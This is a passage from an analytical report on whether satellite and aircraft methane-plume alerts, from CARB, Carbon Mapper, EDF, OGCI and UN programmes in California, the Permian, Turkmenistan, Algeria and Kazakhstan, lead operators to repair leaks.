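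The most detailed record is CARB's *Summary Report of the 2020, 2021, and 2023 Airborne Methane Plume Mapping* (2024), which covers flights in November 2020, November 2021 and June 2023. The University of Arizona flew the first survey and Carbon Mapper the other two. In 2020 CARB followed up only at sites whose owners had volunteered. Before the later surveys it told the industry that flights were coming, but not which sites they would cover.

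CARB usually received preliminary images one to three days after a flight. Software compared each plume with maps of wells, landfills and property boundaries, and an analyst chose the most likely operator. CARB then emailed that operator a picture of the plume over its equipment and asked it to inspect the site, repair any leak and return a form. It sent the email an average of five days after the first detection.

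In one case from June 2023, the process worked as intended. Flights on 12 and 14 June recorded a plume of about 200 kg per hour, and CARB emailed the operator on 16 June. On 20 June the operator found a leak in a low-pressure gas line and repaired it the same day. A flight on 27 June detected no plume.

### What operators found

CARB sent 245 notices to 75 operators. The table adds up their answers over the three surveys.

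| Operator's answer | Oil and gas | Landfills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak the operator hadn't known about, now stopped | 58 | 39 | 97 (40%) |
| Maintenance, construction or other temporary work | 30 | 37 | 67 (27%) |
| Normal operation within the rules | 29 | 1 | 30 (12%) |
| Inspected but found no source | 28 | 9 | 37 (15%) |
| No answer | 2 | 12 | 14 (6%) |

CARB reports that operators eventually stopped all 97 unknown leaks, but its definition of that category included only leaks that the operator could stop. The answers also come from the operators, who have an incentive to describe a fault as maintenance. In 31% of the temporary cases, nobody inspected the site, usually because the operator had matched the plume to its own work records.

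Where operators found no source, the leak may have stopped before the crew arrived, or the plume may have been a false alarm.

Most of the unknown leaks were ordinary maintenance failures. Of the 29 at oil and gas sites in 2020 and 2021, 11 came from tanks and pressure relief devices and 10 from holes, cracks and bad connections in pipelines. At landfills, half came from the surface, where the cover had cracked or the gas collection system wasn't applying enough suction, and half from the collection equipment.

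Crews repaired such faults a median of 8 days after first detection for oil and gas and 12 days for landfills. Landfill operators took much longer to report what they had done. Their median reply came after 52 days, and one took 227. If CARB had counted only the replies it received within 30 days, most of its landfill notices would have appeared unanswered, including many about leaks that crews had already repaired.

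### Repeated flights over the Permian

NASA's *Study Identifies Methane ‘Super-Emitters’ in Largest US Oilfield* describes a month of flights over the Permian in 2019, from which researchers analysed 1,100 sources above 10 kg per hour. The 123 most persistent sources, which showed a plume on at least half of the return flights, produced 29% of the emissions. The researchers judged that the least persistent sources, about two-thirds of the total, were probably planned operations. They inferred this from the pattern of plumes, whereas CARB asked the operators. Both studies suggest that many plumes would disappear without a repair.

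EDF ran its own project in the Permian from 2019 to 2021, using aircraft, towers and vehicles, and shared the results with operators. On 23 September 2020 it detected a gas facility in Midland County, Texas, emitting 12 tonnes of methane per hour. EDF told the operator immediately, and emissions stabilised within about 24 hours, according to EDF's *PermianMAP Final Report* (2021). Satellite data showed at least a dozen large releases there since July, totalling around 16,000 tonnes. The operator had evidently not fixed the problem in two months, so EDF's call may well be why emissions stabilised. But the earlier releases seem to have been temporary, so this one might also have ended soon without the call.

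A helicopter survey in November 2021 was less encouraging. The crew returned to nearly all the sites where earlier surveys had found emissions, and nearly half were still emitting or had started again. EDF's *Permian Oil and Gas Sites Continue to Emit Massive Amounts of Methane* reports that this often happened after operators had received a warning. Some operators may have ignored the warning. Others may have repaired one leak and then had another, since the survey found that leaks at smaller well sites often came from different equipment at different times.

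EDF estimated that the median share of gas lost from big sources at 14 large producers fell from 1.31% in autumn 2019 to 0.56% two years later. Several companies had started flying their own surveys by then, possibly because of EDF's work. But EDF cautions that the trend is hard to interpret because drilling activity changed sharply during the pandemic.

Publishing Carbon Mapper's data was not enough to stop the worst sites, which emitted methane for years. Carbon Mapper's *Dozens of “super-emitting” oil and gas facilities leaked methane pollution* (2022) identified about 30 facilities that had emitted persistently between 2019 and 2021, and Carbon Mapper put the data online. Gathering pipelines, which carry gas from wells to processing plants, made up nearly a fifth of the persistent sources. Carbon Mapper flew again in 2024 over an area with 98% of New Mexico's Permian production. Carbon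 Mapper's *The Near-Term Mitigation Opportunity of Super-Emitters* (2025) reports that 19 facilities had exceeded 100 kg per hour in every survey year since 2019. Together they averaged 6.1 tonnes per hour, or about 53,000 tonnes a year.

### The first Tanager-1 repair

Tanager-1 reached orbit in August 2024. On 9 October it recorded a large plume over the Texas part of the Permian, which Carbon Mapper (2024) traced to a gathering pipeline. The preliminary estimate was about 7,000 kg per hour, 35 times the rate of the gas-line leak in California. Carbon Mapper told a state agency and the federal government, and they told the operator, who repaired the pipeline voluntarily. On 24 October the satellite passed over again and detected no methane.

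This counts as verified mitigation. Even one image showing no plume is fairly good evidence of a repair here, because a hole in a pipeline rarely closes by itself.

It is less certain that the alert caused the repair. Carbon Mapper's announcement doesn't give the date of the repair or say whether the operator already knew about the leak. Carbon Mapper's 2022 figures imply a gas price of about $260 per tonne, so the pipeline was losing almost $44,000 of gas a day. The operator therefore had a good reason to act and might eventually have noticed the loss without the alert. The alert could still have prevented a lot of pollution, because each extra month at 7,000 kg per hour would have released about 5,000 tonnes of methane.

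### From one pipeline to 460 notices

In August 2025 Carbon Mapper began regularly notifying regulators and operators in selected parts of the United States. By December it had sent 60 notifications about more than 50 sources. It confirmed repairs or other mitigation at 10 of those sources, and recipients acknowledged the notice and an investigation at five more, according to OneStop ESG's *Carbon Mapper and UNEP IMEO Partner to Scale Satellite Methane Detection*. The mitigation rate was just under 20%, about half the 40% that CARB had recorded on its flights. Carbon Mapper says the confirmations came from state agencies, operators and follow-up observations, but doesn't say that every case had all three, so a few of the ten may be based only on the operator's report.

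In 2026 the programme sent 460 notices in 13 states by late October, or about 46 a month, up from 12 a month in 2025. Carbon Mapper's chief executive, Riley Duren, told Colman, Weise and Schonhardt (2026, *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug*) that about half of the recipients responded. He blamed the lack of response from the rest on weak or uneven incentives across states, a shortage of staff and the lack of a national policy. The share of notices that received a response may differ, because one company may receive many notices.

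A second satellite, Tanager-2, should make these notices more useful. On 10 October 2026, nine days after Tanager-2's launch, Tanager-1 detected a plume in the Texas Permian, and Tanager-2 confirmed it two days later. If Carbon Mapper can recheck sources that soon, it can prioritize persistent leaks and spend less time on maintenance jobs that end the same afternoon. Planet plans five of these satellites, according to Carbon Mapper's *The Tanager-2 Satellite Prepares for Launch* (2026).

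### How California runs its system

California is the most committed buyer of the satellites' data. The state budgeted $100 million for plume data, according to CARB's *California launches first-in-the-nation satellite project to reduce methane leaks*, and began receiving it in May 2025. Planet runs the satellite, Carbon Mapper finds and measures the plumes, and CARB contacts the operators and confirms the repairs.

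In *From Detection to Mitigation*, CARB staff Phillips, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a partly automated version of the process used for the flights. Software matches each plume to a facility. Employees check the match, then email the operator instructions and a form designed for that type of site. Landfill managers answer questions about gas collection wells, and oil companies about valves and tanks. Operators also report whether the release was unintentional, temporary or part of a normal process, and what they repaired. CARB can use the answers to learn which parts fail most often. It publishes the plumes after 30 days and tracks notices and repairs on a public dashboard.

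The satellite passes over California four or five times a week, so CARB can check a site again soon after a repair. In early July 2025, CARB notified an operator in Kern County, the centre of the state's oil industry, about a leak from failing equipment. The operator repaired it within 24 hours, according to CARB's *California’s methane satellite helps stop 10 large leaks*. In late August 2026, an operator in the Midway-Sunset field traced a plume to a flange on top of a storage tank and repaired it the same day.

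The project had helped stop 10 large leaks by November 2025, all at oil and gas sites, and 26 by June 2026. In October 2026, Newsroom America's *Newsom Touts Second Methane-Detecting Satellite* (2026) reported a total of 50, with 20 at oil and gas facilities and 30 at landfills. These figures come from a governor's office and a regulator that want to show results. The announcement also doesn't say how many leaks CARB had notified operators about, so a success rate can't be calculated from it.

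The programme is expensive compared with its benefits so far. CARB's *California Satellite Methane Project Fact Sheet* (2026) estimates that the programme saved more than $800,000 of gas and avoided more than $3 million of climate damage in its first eight months. At that rate, the benefits would take over 17 years to reach $100 million. But both estimates are minimums, and the number of leaks stopped has grown fivefold since November 2025. CARB also had only one satellite in those eight months. Its 83 scans totalled about 110,000 square kilometres, so they covered at most about a quarter of the state.

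More scans won't do much to cut methane from livestock. Dairies and other livestock operations emit over half of California's methane, but most of it is too spread out to form a plume. CARB (2026) reports that 80% of flights over dairies detected nothing. The plumes that flights do detect often come from leaks in digesters, the tanks and covered ponds where farms turn manure into gas. Operators can usually repair those leaks quickly.

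### The oil companies' own campaign

The Oil and Gas Climate Initiative (OGCI) is a group of 12 large oil companies, including Aramco, ExxonMobil and Shell, that produce about a quarter of the world's oil and gas. Since 2021 it has provided satellite data and technical help to local operators in countries including Iraq, Kazakhstan, Algeria and Egypt. A local engineer may well be more open with another oil company than with an environmental group or a regulator.

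In March 2026, OGCI (2026) announced that it would add Tanager data to this work. It called the approach successful but gave no number of sites, replies or repairs. UNEP also sends alerts to Iraq, Kazakhstan and Algeria, so even a published total might include some repairs that UNEP also counts.

OGCI has been more open about how an operator should handle a notice. Its *Satellite methane detection response playbook* (2025) sets out six steps for companies that may not own a methane camera.

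1. Check the location. The operator looks for any of its facilities or pipelines within about 100 metres of the plume. It also checks that its maps use the same coordinate system as the notice, because a mismatch can move a location by hundreds of metres.
2. Find the source. Staff list the equipment that could release gas at the reported rate, then look through maintenance logs and flare records. If these don't explain the plume, a crew visits the site.
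3. Repair the leak, starting with the largest or most dangerous.
4. Return to the source to confirm that the gas has stopped.
5. Record what happened and reply to whoever sent the notice.
6. Use the findings to prevent similar releases.

Under the playbook, staff should assume the true rate is between half and twice the estimate, unless the notice gives a margin of error. For a reported rate of 500 kg per hour, they should look for equipment that can release at least 250 kg per hour. An unlit flare or a badly damaged tank could release that much, but the exhaust from one compressor engine could not. If nothing is large enough, several smaller sources close together may have looked like a single plume.

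The advice is sensible, and the warning about coordinates could help explain why some operators search and find nothing. But a company that checks its records first might find a maintenance job on roughly the right date, conclude that it explains the plume, and never discover a broken valve nearby. The playbook would be more convincing if OGCI published how often operators who followed it found a leak.

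### Why California gets more answers

| Programme | Who contacts the operator | Share answered | Share with a confirmed or reported repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| California flights, 2020–2023 | State regulator | 94% of notices | 40% of notices |
| Carbon Mapper, August–December 2025 | Carbon Mapper or a regulator | At least 15 of 50-odd sources | 10 of 50-odd sources |
| Carbon Mapper, 2026 | Carbon Mapper | About half of recipients | – |
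| UN alerts, 2025 | Usually the government | 12% of sources | About 2% of sources |

Some of the gap comes from different definitions. UNEP leaves out simple acknowledgements, and including them would have raised its 2024 rate to 43%. If Duren's "half" includes them, Carbon Mapper's result may be much closer to UNEP's than it appears in the table. The differences in repair figures are harder to explain this way, because every programme in the table counts only repairs that somebody reported or confirmed.

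Legal power probably explains a good part of the difference. At the time of the flights, no California rule required a company to respond to a plume image, but oil and gas operators answered 99% of the notices, knowing that the sender enforced the state's methane rules and could send an inspector. The state has since required oil and gas operators to inspect after a satellite notice and, under the California Code of Regulations, to report within 72 hours of inspecting. When CARB's *California Satellite Methane Project* described the programme, the regulator was still considering a similar change for landfills. Yet 30 of the 50 leaks stopped were at landfills, so a specific duty to act on satellite data doesn't seem essential.

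A legal duty may not be enough either, as New Mexico shows. Two campaign groups, the Gas Leaks Project and Earthworks, counted 166 major leaks at 121 oil and gas facilities there over 16 months. Few of them appeared in the reports that operators must file with the state, according to KSFR's *Satellite Detects 166 Major Methane Leaks* (2026). New Mexico's rule relies on companies to report their own leaks, whereas California's regulator sends the operator a picture of a particular plume and expects a response, which is much harder to ignore.

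Having staff helps because someone has to find the right company and keep asking. In 2021 and 2023, CARB and its partners identified the owner of all but seven sources, sometimes with help from other agencies and trade groups. But staffing can't fully explain who responds, since Yemen answers far more of the UN's alerts than the much better-resourced United States does.

The use of volunteers in 2020 made little difference to the response rate. Operators answered 98% of notices that year, 95% in 2021 and 92% in 2023, when CARB no longer asked for volunteers. CARB's choice of sites is a more serious problem for the comparison, because it sent notices only when the image was good and the owner was clear. A programme that wrote to operators about every doubtful plume would get more denials and fewer repairs, even if the companies were equally cooperative.

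Leaks that stop on their own can make any of these programmes look more effective than it is. If CARB had relied only on later images, it could have credited its notices with ending the 67 temporary releases as well as the 97 unknown leaks, which would have given it a success rate of 67% instead of 40%. In its report, CARB describes a tank that was venting during maintenance and accepts that the release would probably have ended just as soon without a notice.

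Some of the 97 repairs would have happened later anyway. In 2021, CARB asked oil and gas operators whether routine inspections would have found their leaks. Operators answered for only 19 leaks, and said inspections would have missed four of them because the equipment was exempt. For the other 15, the notice mainly saved time. With inspections every three months, the next one would be about 45 days away on average, whereas the median repair took 8 days from detection. Repairing a leak of 200 kg per hour 37 days earlier prevents about 180 tonnes of emissions.

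Notifying an operator can prevent much more methane from escaping when nobody inspects the equipment, because the same leak would release about 1,750 tonnes in a year. California's exempt heavy-oil wells are the obvious candidates. According to EDF, CARB based the 2018 exemption on emissions that the industry had reported in 1993 and 1995.

Carbon Mapper could measure the effect of its notices better than anyone has so far by comparing leaks it reported to operators with similar leaks it didn't. There should be many unreported leaks to use, because it has published over 14,000 Tanager plumes worldwide but sent only about 520 notices in its US programme. The comparison would be fairest if it chose at random which sources to report first whenever it had more plumes than its staff could handle.

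## Three producer countries: Turkmenistan, Algeria and Kazakhstan

California's regulator can send inspectors to private companies. In Turkmenistan and Algeria, state-owned companies run most of the oil and gas industry, so the government that receives an alert also owns the company it would have to confront. Kazakhstan also has a large state company, alongside private and foreign ones. Operators in the three countries have stopped at least 17 large leaks after UN alerts, and the alerts very probably caused some of those repairs. But the repairs have barely reduced Turkmenistan's emissions, and Algeria has only one well-documented case.

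### Turkmenistan

In 2022 Itziar Irakulis-Loitxate, Luis Guanter and colleagues published a peer-reviewed survey of Turkmenistan's Caspian coast. They combined three sets of satellite data and found 29 large methane sources active between 2017 and 2020. All were at fields that mainly produce oil, where gas comes up as a by-product, and 24 of them were unlit flares. Older images showed similar releases going back decades.

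Over 20 years, an unlit flare causes about 29 times as much warming as one that burns the same gas completely, because each tonne of methane burned produces only 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The survey also found that venting had increased as flaring declined. Satellites mapped flames for years before they could pick out methane plumes, so an operator that let its flare go out could have appeared to be wasting less gas. Nobody has shown that Turkmen operators did this deliberately, and broken igniters would produce the same pattern.

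Turkmenistan's leaks became widely known in 2023, when the Guardian published stories based on data from Kayrros. According to Aris (2026), *Turkmenistan starts plugging its methane mega-leaks*, the newspaper reported in March that Turkmenistan had more super-emitting leaks than any other country. In May it reported that methane from the country's two main fossil fuel fields had caused more warming in 2022 than all of the United Kingdom's carbon emissions. The International Intrigue newsletter item *Massive methane leaks in Turkmenistan* puts that methane at the equivalent of 366 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

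At 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of methane, that is about 4.6 million tonnes of methane. Over 100 years, methane is only about 28 times as powerful as carbon dioxide, so on that timescale the same gas would equal about 128 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, well below the UK's emissions. The leaks were very large on either timescale, at nearly 6% of the methane the IEA attributes to the world's oil and gas industry in a year.

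UNEP soon began notifying the government of methane leaks directly. Turkmenistan received 388 of the 1,225 notices UNEP sent worldwide in the first nine months of 2024, more than any other country, according to Argus Media. In the year to August 2026 it received 192. UNEP had switched from reporting plumes to reporting sources in the meantime, so the drop doesn't show that there were fewer leaks.

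Turkmenistan's government has said little in public about its methane emissions. In December 2023 it joined the Global Methane Pledge, a voluntary agreement in which countries aim to cut the world's human-caused methane emissions by at least 30% between 2020 and 2030. The foreign ministry and the state companies Turkmengaz and Turkmenoil did not comment when Carrington (2026) reported on the first repairs in *‘Breakthrough’ as Turkmenistan starts fixing ‘mindboggling’ methane mega-leaks*. Turkmen officials have claimed that operators repair leaks within days, according to The Daily Tribune's *Energy sector methane emissions linger near record highs*.

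That claim is true of some repairs only if the time is counted from the latest alert. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues describe seven separate releases that satellites recorded from July 2024 onwards at Northern Balguyy, in the Abadanchylyk field. UNEP notified the operator in October 2024 and again in May and June 2025. After the last notice, Turkmengaz investigated, found badly worn pipelines and repaired them. On 22 June satellites detected two more leaks in the same field, and crews repaired both on 24 June. But UNEP had already reported one of those two leaks in October 2024, about eight months earlier.

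The alerts probably led to these three repairs. Progres.Online's *UNEP highlights reaction to methane emissions in Turkmenistan* reports that, according to UNEP, the country is short of detection equipment. Crews may therefore have had no other way to find the leaks. The October notices show that one alert wasn't always enough.

Five other repairs bring the total to eight. The Times of Central Asia's *Turkmenistan Methane Emissions Under Scrutiny After 192 UN Alerts* (2026) dates two to November 2024, two at the Dauletabad gas field to February 2026 and one in Lebap Province to March 2026. One of the November 2024 leaks came from a faulty well, and the Lebap leak came from a corroded pipeline. The Dauletabad leaks may have been unlit flares. *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* (Baker, 2026) reports that two of the leaks stopped in 2026 were at gas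 wells where water in the gas made it impossible to keep a flare burning, but it doesn't give their location.

Some alerts had a smaller effect. Progres.Online's *Response to methane emissions in Turkmenistan* describes a flare that an operator failed to light, which released methane for 48 hours until the leak stopped on its own. The alert may have played no part in ending the leak, but it prompted Turkmengaz to issue a warning about lighting flares properly.

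The eight repairs have made little difference to the national total. Baker reports that the six sources stopped in 2026, in four countries, had released the equivalent of 2.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide since 2023, and that an Iraqi flare accounted for 1.7 million tonnes of this. The other five, including all three in Turkmenistan, released about 0.5 million tonnes, or roughly 18,000 tonnes of methane at Baker's conversion rate. Oil and gas operations in the Turkmen part of the Amu Darya basin emit that much methane in about eight days, by MethaneSAT's estimate.

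Turkmengaz has reported much better progress. Progres.Online cites company figures in which daily methane emissions fell from 22.9 tonnes to 11.6 tonnes between January and September 2025. But MethaneSAT's estimate for the Amu Darya basin is about 2,350 tonnes a day, roughly 100 times the company's starting figure. Turkmengaz may be counting only the leaks its own staff have found, in which case it could halve its reported emissions without any change visible from space.

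Emissions were rising before the repairs. The Times of Central Asia cites a study that found methane emissions on the western coast rose by about 7% a year between 2020 and 2023, roughly in line with gas production. The IEA found that emissions from super-emitter events across the country grew by more than 15% a year, which would compound to over 50% in three years. Some of the growth in detections may be due to better instruments, a point Caspian Post's *Turkmenistan Tops Global Methane Emissions in Oil and Gas Sector* makes about the past two years, when newer satellites began to map medium-sized leaks.

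Those trends end before the first repair, so they can't show whether the repairs helped. More recent data show that very large leaks have continued. Turkmenistan has 15 of the 25 entries in UCLA Law's *Spotlight on the Top 25 Methane Plumes in 2025*, which ranks oil and gas sites by their largest measured emission rates (The Insider, *Fifteen of the world's 25 largest methane "mega-leaks" occur in Turkmenistan*). Countries with clear skies are more likely to appear in the ranking, but that can't explain why Turkmenistan has so many more entries than other desert producers.

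Turkmenistan's policy also shows little sign of change. bne IntelliNews' *Data on super-polluting plumes show Turkmenistan's joining of Global Methane Pledge* (2026) argues that joining the pledge has achieved little. The pledge sets no targets for individual countries, so joining committed Turkmenistan to very little. In October 2025 the EU and Germany paid for a workshop on implementing the pledge, according to EEAS's *From Global Pledge to Local Action* (2025), and in March 2026 UNDP began training ministry staff (UNDP, 2026). Turkmenistan isn't among the five countries in the region that the IEA names as having methane measures in their latest climate plans.

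### Algeria

The Algerian leak was at Hassi Messaoud, the country's oldest and largest oil field. UNEP's *Satellite data to methane action*, a two-page account of the case, reports a plume in every high-quality image since 2013 and signs of one as early as 1999. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues averaged the emission rates from 2024 to get 27,500 tonnes a year, or about 3.1 tonnes per hour. If the rate had been the same since 2013, the site would have released about 300,000 tonnes by the time the leak stopped.

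Scientists had published images of the emissions in 2021, and the leak continued for another three years. From June 2024 UNEP sent several notices to the Algerian government, which named contacts to deal with them. In September UNEP held a training course in Algeria and showed this leak to officials and to staff of Sonatrach, the national oil company. The government's contacts promised to investigate. A satellite image from 7 October still showed a plume, but one from 14 October was the first on record to show none.

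This is an unusually strong case because the operator itself told UNEP, on a feedback form, that the notices had led it to act. Operators repeated this publicly at COP29, the UN climate conference that November. They may have been glad to have a success to announce there, but Sonatrach already owned the site in 2021, when the images came out, and the leak had hardly changed since. The main difference in 2024 was that UNEP had contacted the people responsible and kept following up.

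It isn't clear what the operator repaired. UNEP calls the source an oil well, Mateo-Garcia and colleagues call it a gas disposal facility, and Aris attributes the leak to a faulty flare that had been a problem for nearly 40 years. If crews relit a flare, the site still wastes the gas and emits carbon dioxide. If they captured the gas, Sonatrach can sell it but probably had to pay for new equipment.

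There is good evidence that the leak stopped. Before October, every clear image had shown a plume, so even one without a plume was hard to explain as a pause between releases. Several satellites then confirmed the result. UNEP puts the detection limit over Algeria's bright desert at around 0.5 tonnes per hour, so the site could still be leaking at up to about 16% of its former rate without satellites detecting it.

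The evidence that the repair lasted is slightly weaker. The series of observations that Mateo-Garcia and colleagues published covers only 2024, which ended 11 weeks after the leak stopped. At one satellite pass every two days, those weeks would give up to 39 images. The researchers still described the repair as permanent in April 2026, and Bloomberg Philanthropies used it as the main example of success that June. UNEP keeps checking such sites, so its analysts would probably have noticed if a plume of the old size had returned.

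Other Algerian leaks have had less attention. None of the 19 mitigations UNEP documented in the following year, or the 11 it had announced in 2026 by November, was in Algeria. UNEP may have confirmed others in late 2025. Satellites still detected around 630 oil and gas emission events in the country in 2025, according to the IEA. A survey of 12 facilities, supported by the oil companies' group OGCI, found that the main cause of emissions in Algeria and Egypt was burn pits that didn't burn all their gas.

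The IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* reports that satellites detected fewer super-emitting events in Algeria than before, but the agency doesn't explain the drop or connect it with alerts. Algeria has not joined the Global Methane Pledge. Together, Algeria, Iran and Iraq produce about 10% of the world's oil but account for 40% of flaring. Many of their flares are within 20 km of a gas pipeline, so companies could often sell the gas if someone paid to connect it.

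### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's most famous methane leak began on 9 June 2023, when a well at the Karaturun East field blew out and caught fire while a contractor was drilling it for Buzachi Neft, a private company. Finding the leak did not require a satellite. The well burned for more than six months, until crews sealed it on 25 December.

Kayrros spotted the methane plumes by satellite, and scientists at the Polytechnic University of Valencia and the Dutch space research institute SRON confirmed them with data from several satellites. They estimated that roughly 130,000 tonnes of methane escaped without burning, an average of about 27 tonnes per hour. The leak at Hassi Messaoud would have taken nearly five years to release that much.

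Buzachi Neft denied that a substantial amount of methane had escaped. It told the BBC that the well contained very little gas, that any methane would have burned as it came out, and that the white clouds visible from space were water vapour. The scientists had considered water vapour, but it is an unlikely explanation because several instruments measured the plumes over months. Regional environmental officials also recorded methane above the legal limit near the well, which is hard to reconcile with the company's account. A fire would have destroyed some of the methane, but the satellites measured only the methane that had not burned.

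An official investigation found that Buzachi Neft had failed to supervise the drilling properly, and also blamed the contractor. The energy ministry called the blowout a complicated accident with no standard solution. The satellite data did little to speed up the repair, because the company and the government knew about the fire from the first day. The data were useful because they contradicted the operator's account of the leak's size. Without them, the 130,000 tonnes would probably have been missing from any record of Kazakhstan's emissions.

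Kazakhstan's other leaks are more typical of those UNEP reports. In June 2023 EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station, detected methane from a site in the Middle Caspian Basin. A year later, UNEP's software found nine plumes there in five weeks, averaging 2.3 tonnes per hour. UNEP notified the government and the company, whose staff traced the gas to a faulty valve and replaced it on 7 April 2025. Later images from several instruments showed no plume.

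The repair worked, but it came 228 days after the last of the nine plumes. If the valve leaked at the same rate throughout, it released about 12,600 tonnes in that time. No public account explains the delay. The company may have needed to order a part or wait for a shutdown.

UNEP has confirmed that emissions stopped at eight Kazakh sites between October 2024 and March 2026, according to the Times of Central Asia. Sustainability Online reports at least one more by November. Kazakhstan received 38 alerts in the year to August 2026 and Turkmenistan received 192, so Kazakhstan has stopped as many leaks as Turkmenistan from far fewer alerts.

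The government has gone further on policy than the other two. In September 2025 it signed an agreement with the Global Methane Hub, a philanthropic fund, to write its first national methane plan. Carbon Mapper reports that the plan will use satellites, including Tanager, to monitor large releases from oil and gas sites and landfills. The government has also promised to cut leaks from energy and waste by 42% by 2035 and is preparing rules on leak detection, equipment and reporting.

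So far, though, these are plans. Kazakhstan already fines companies for methane emissions, but the IEA considers the penalties quite low and notes exemptions. It is unclear how much the alerts or the blowout influenced the new policies. The blowout gave the government an obvious reason to act, but Kazakhstan, unlike its neighbours, was already emitting less methane per unit of fuel produced than the global average.

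### Why operators repaired some leaks

These three countries are among the best documented, partly because operators there repaired something or had an accident too big to hide. They show that even a secretive government with state-owned producers may respond to alerts, but not how often such governments do. Three countries are also too few to separate the effects of ownership, customers, foreign help, cost and embarrassment. The IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026 Documentation* (2026) classes the emissions data for all three as limited, so even the totals are uncertain.

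| | Turkmenistan | Algeria | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main operators | State-owned | State-owned | State-owned, private and foreign |
| Main export customers | China | Europe | Europe, mostly for oil |
| Outside help with methane | UNEP, UNDP, EU and Germany | UNEP | UNEP and the Global Methane Hub |
| What crews repaired | Pipelines, wells and flares | Accounts differ | A valve, in the best-described case |
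| Press coverage before the first repair | Heavy, from 2023 | Little | Heavy, about the blowout |
| Leaks stopped after UN alerts | 8 | 1 well-documented case | At least 9 |

State ownership could help or hinder repairs. A minister can order a state company to fix a pipeline without going to court, but may also prefer to protect it from criticism. Under the same state ownership, Turkmengaz left one leak unrepaired for about eight months after UNEP first reported it, then repaired it within two days of another detection. Iran's oil industry is also state-owned, and Aris reports that Iran answered none of its alerts in the year to August 2026. Sanctions make some equipment hard for Iran to buy, but they don't prevent it from replying to alerts.

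The only outright denial came from a private company, Buzachi Neft, which faced possible penalties and so had a reason to dispute the size of the leak. A state company has less to fear from a fine, since it would be paying its owner. This case is weak evidence about private companies in general, because a burning well that released 130,000 tonnes of methane has little in common with a worn pipeline.

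Export customers don't explain the pattern well either. China is the main buyer of Turkmen gas, as S&P Global's *Turkmenistan Oil Gas Risk Commentary* notes, and there is no sign that it has demanded repairs. Algeria already sells most of its gas to Europe, where buyers and regulators care more about methane, yet it has fewer documented repairs than Turkmenistan. Future customers may matter more. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that has met Turkmen officials, says the government wants to understand the EU's import standards because it hopes to sell gas to the EU. But Turkmenistan would need a pipeline across the Caspian Sea to export much gas to Europe, and nobody has built one.

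Embarrassment probably played a part in Turkmenistan. Unnamed sources in Ashgabat, the capital, told the Guardian that scrutiny was the critical step in getting the government to work with the UN and the EU. The newspaper had an interest in reporting this about its own investigation, but the claim fits the timing, because the government joined the pledge nine months after the first story. The first repairs came 11 months after that, following hundreds of UN alerts, so the coverage alone can't explain them. Embarrassment is a weaker explanation in Algeria, where the 2021 images attracted little public attention and the repair followed a training course.

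Of the possible reasons for the repairs, direct contact with the operator has the best evidence. In Algeria, the leak was repaired within weeks of UNEP showing it to Sonatrach at a meeting, and in Turkmenistan, crews acted after repeated notices. All three governments have also named focal points, but having one does not guarantee a response. The United States has a focal point and answered none of the 138 alerts it received in the year to August 2026.

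Cost may help explain which leaks operators repaired. The IEA estimates that companies in the region could have avoided around 40% of their oil and gas methane in 2025 through measures that pay for themselves, assuming the companies can sell the gas they save. Repairing a pipeline keeps gas in a system built to sell it, whereas relighting a flare at an oil field costs money and saves no gas to sell. At least four of Turkmenistan's eight repairs were to pipelines, and the three from 2026 were all in the east or south-east of the country. But according to Progres.Online, four of the world's ten biggest emission events in the six months to April 2026 were in western Turkmenistan, near the Caspian Sea, where the 2022 survey had found the unlit flares.

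## Private notice or public naming: press investigations, rankings and disclosure experiments

Turkmenistan had both newspaper coverage and UN alerts before its first repairs, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Anyone who finds a leak can tell the operator privately, publish at once, or tell the operator and publish later. The best experiment on this choice took place in China, where public complaints about polluting plants reduced violations far more than private ones did. But the regulators there could already see the violations in their own data, whereas methane operators often don't know they have a leak. For methane, the evidence modestly favours telling the operator first and publishing soon afterwards.

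### Who hears first

MARS notifies governments first and publishes after 30 days, and California's regulator uses the same delay. Carbon Mapper posts plumes on a public portal and also notifies operators and regulators in parts of the United States. It has also published a list of the most persistent emitters in major oil and gas countries, according to Legal Planet's *Pointing a Finger at Methane* (2025). The STOP Methane Project at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) takes the most public approach, using data from Carbon Mapper's portal to rank the sites with the largest plumes.

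Kayrros is harder to classify as private notice or public naming because it sells its data to clients and gives some of its findings to journalists. An operator may first hear about a plume from a reporter asking for comment.

Publishing data also doesn't guarantee publicity. Emissions from some Permian sites and from the leak at Hassi Messaoud continued for years after data about them became public. Few people outside the field look at plume maps, so a newspaper story or a ranking puts more pressure on an operator than a map alone.

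### Press stories built on Kayrros data

In 2020 Kayrros relied heavily on Sentinel-5P, a satellite with coarse pixels. The Society of Petroleum Engineers reported that Kayrros's automated system could find sources emitting more than 5 tonnes of methane per hour. Kayrros then estimated each source's location and emission rate by modelling how the wind had carried the gas. Several companies may own equipment within one pixel, so a journalist needs other evidence to name the right company.

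Kayrros detected a methane plume over Tatarstan, in Russia, on 4 June 2021 and estimated its rate at 395 tonnes per hour. Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, confirmed to Bloomberg that month that the methane came from emergency repairs to one of its pipelines, and put the total at 1,830 tonnes (*Huge Methane Leak Spotted by Satellite Came From Gazprom Pipeline*). At Kayrros's rate, that much methane would escape in about 4.6 hours, so the two figures are compatible if the release was that short. Gazprom's admission is strong evidence that Kayrros had found the right source, though nobody independent checked the company's total.

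Gazprom also took responsibility for a plume on 24 May, which Kayrros had estimated at 214 tonnes per hour, and for three more in June. It told Bloomberg that the May release came from planned maintenance and followed safety regulations. Gazprom said the June repair had been too urgent to use a mobile compressor, which can pump gas out of a pipe before crews open it, but that it had still avoided 22% of the potential emissions.

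The coverage drew an unusually detailed account from a company that might otherwise have said nothing, but the release was already over. The publicity could at most have led Gazprom to vent less during later repairs, and there is no documented sign that it did. On 5 October another Gazprom repair released 164 tonnes in an hour, according to The Moscow Times' *Satellites Detect Massive Russia Methane Leak* (2021). One more release doesn't prove that nothing had changed. Gazprom admitted that release too, and said it was below government limits. A company that stays within its legal limits can admit to a plume without promising to do anything differently.

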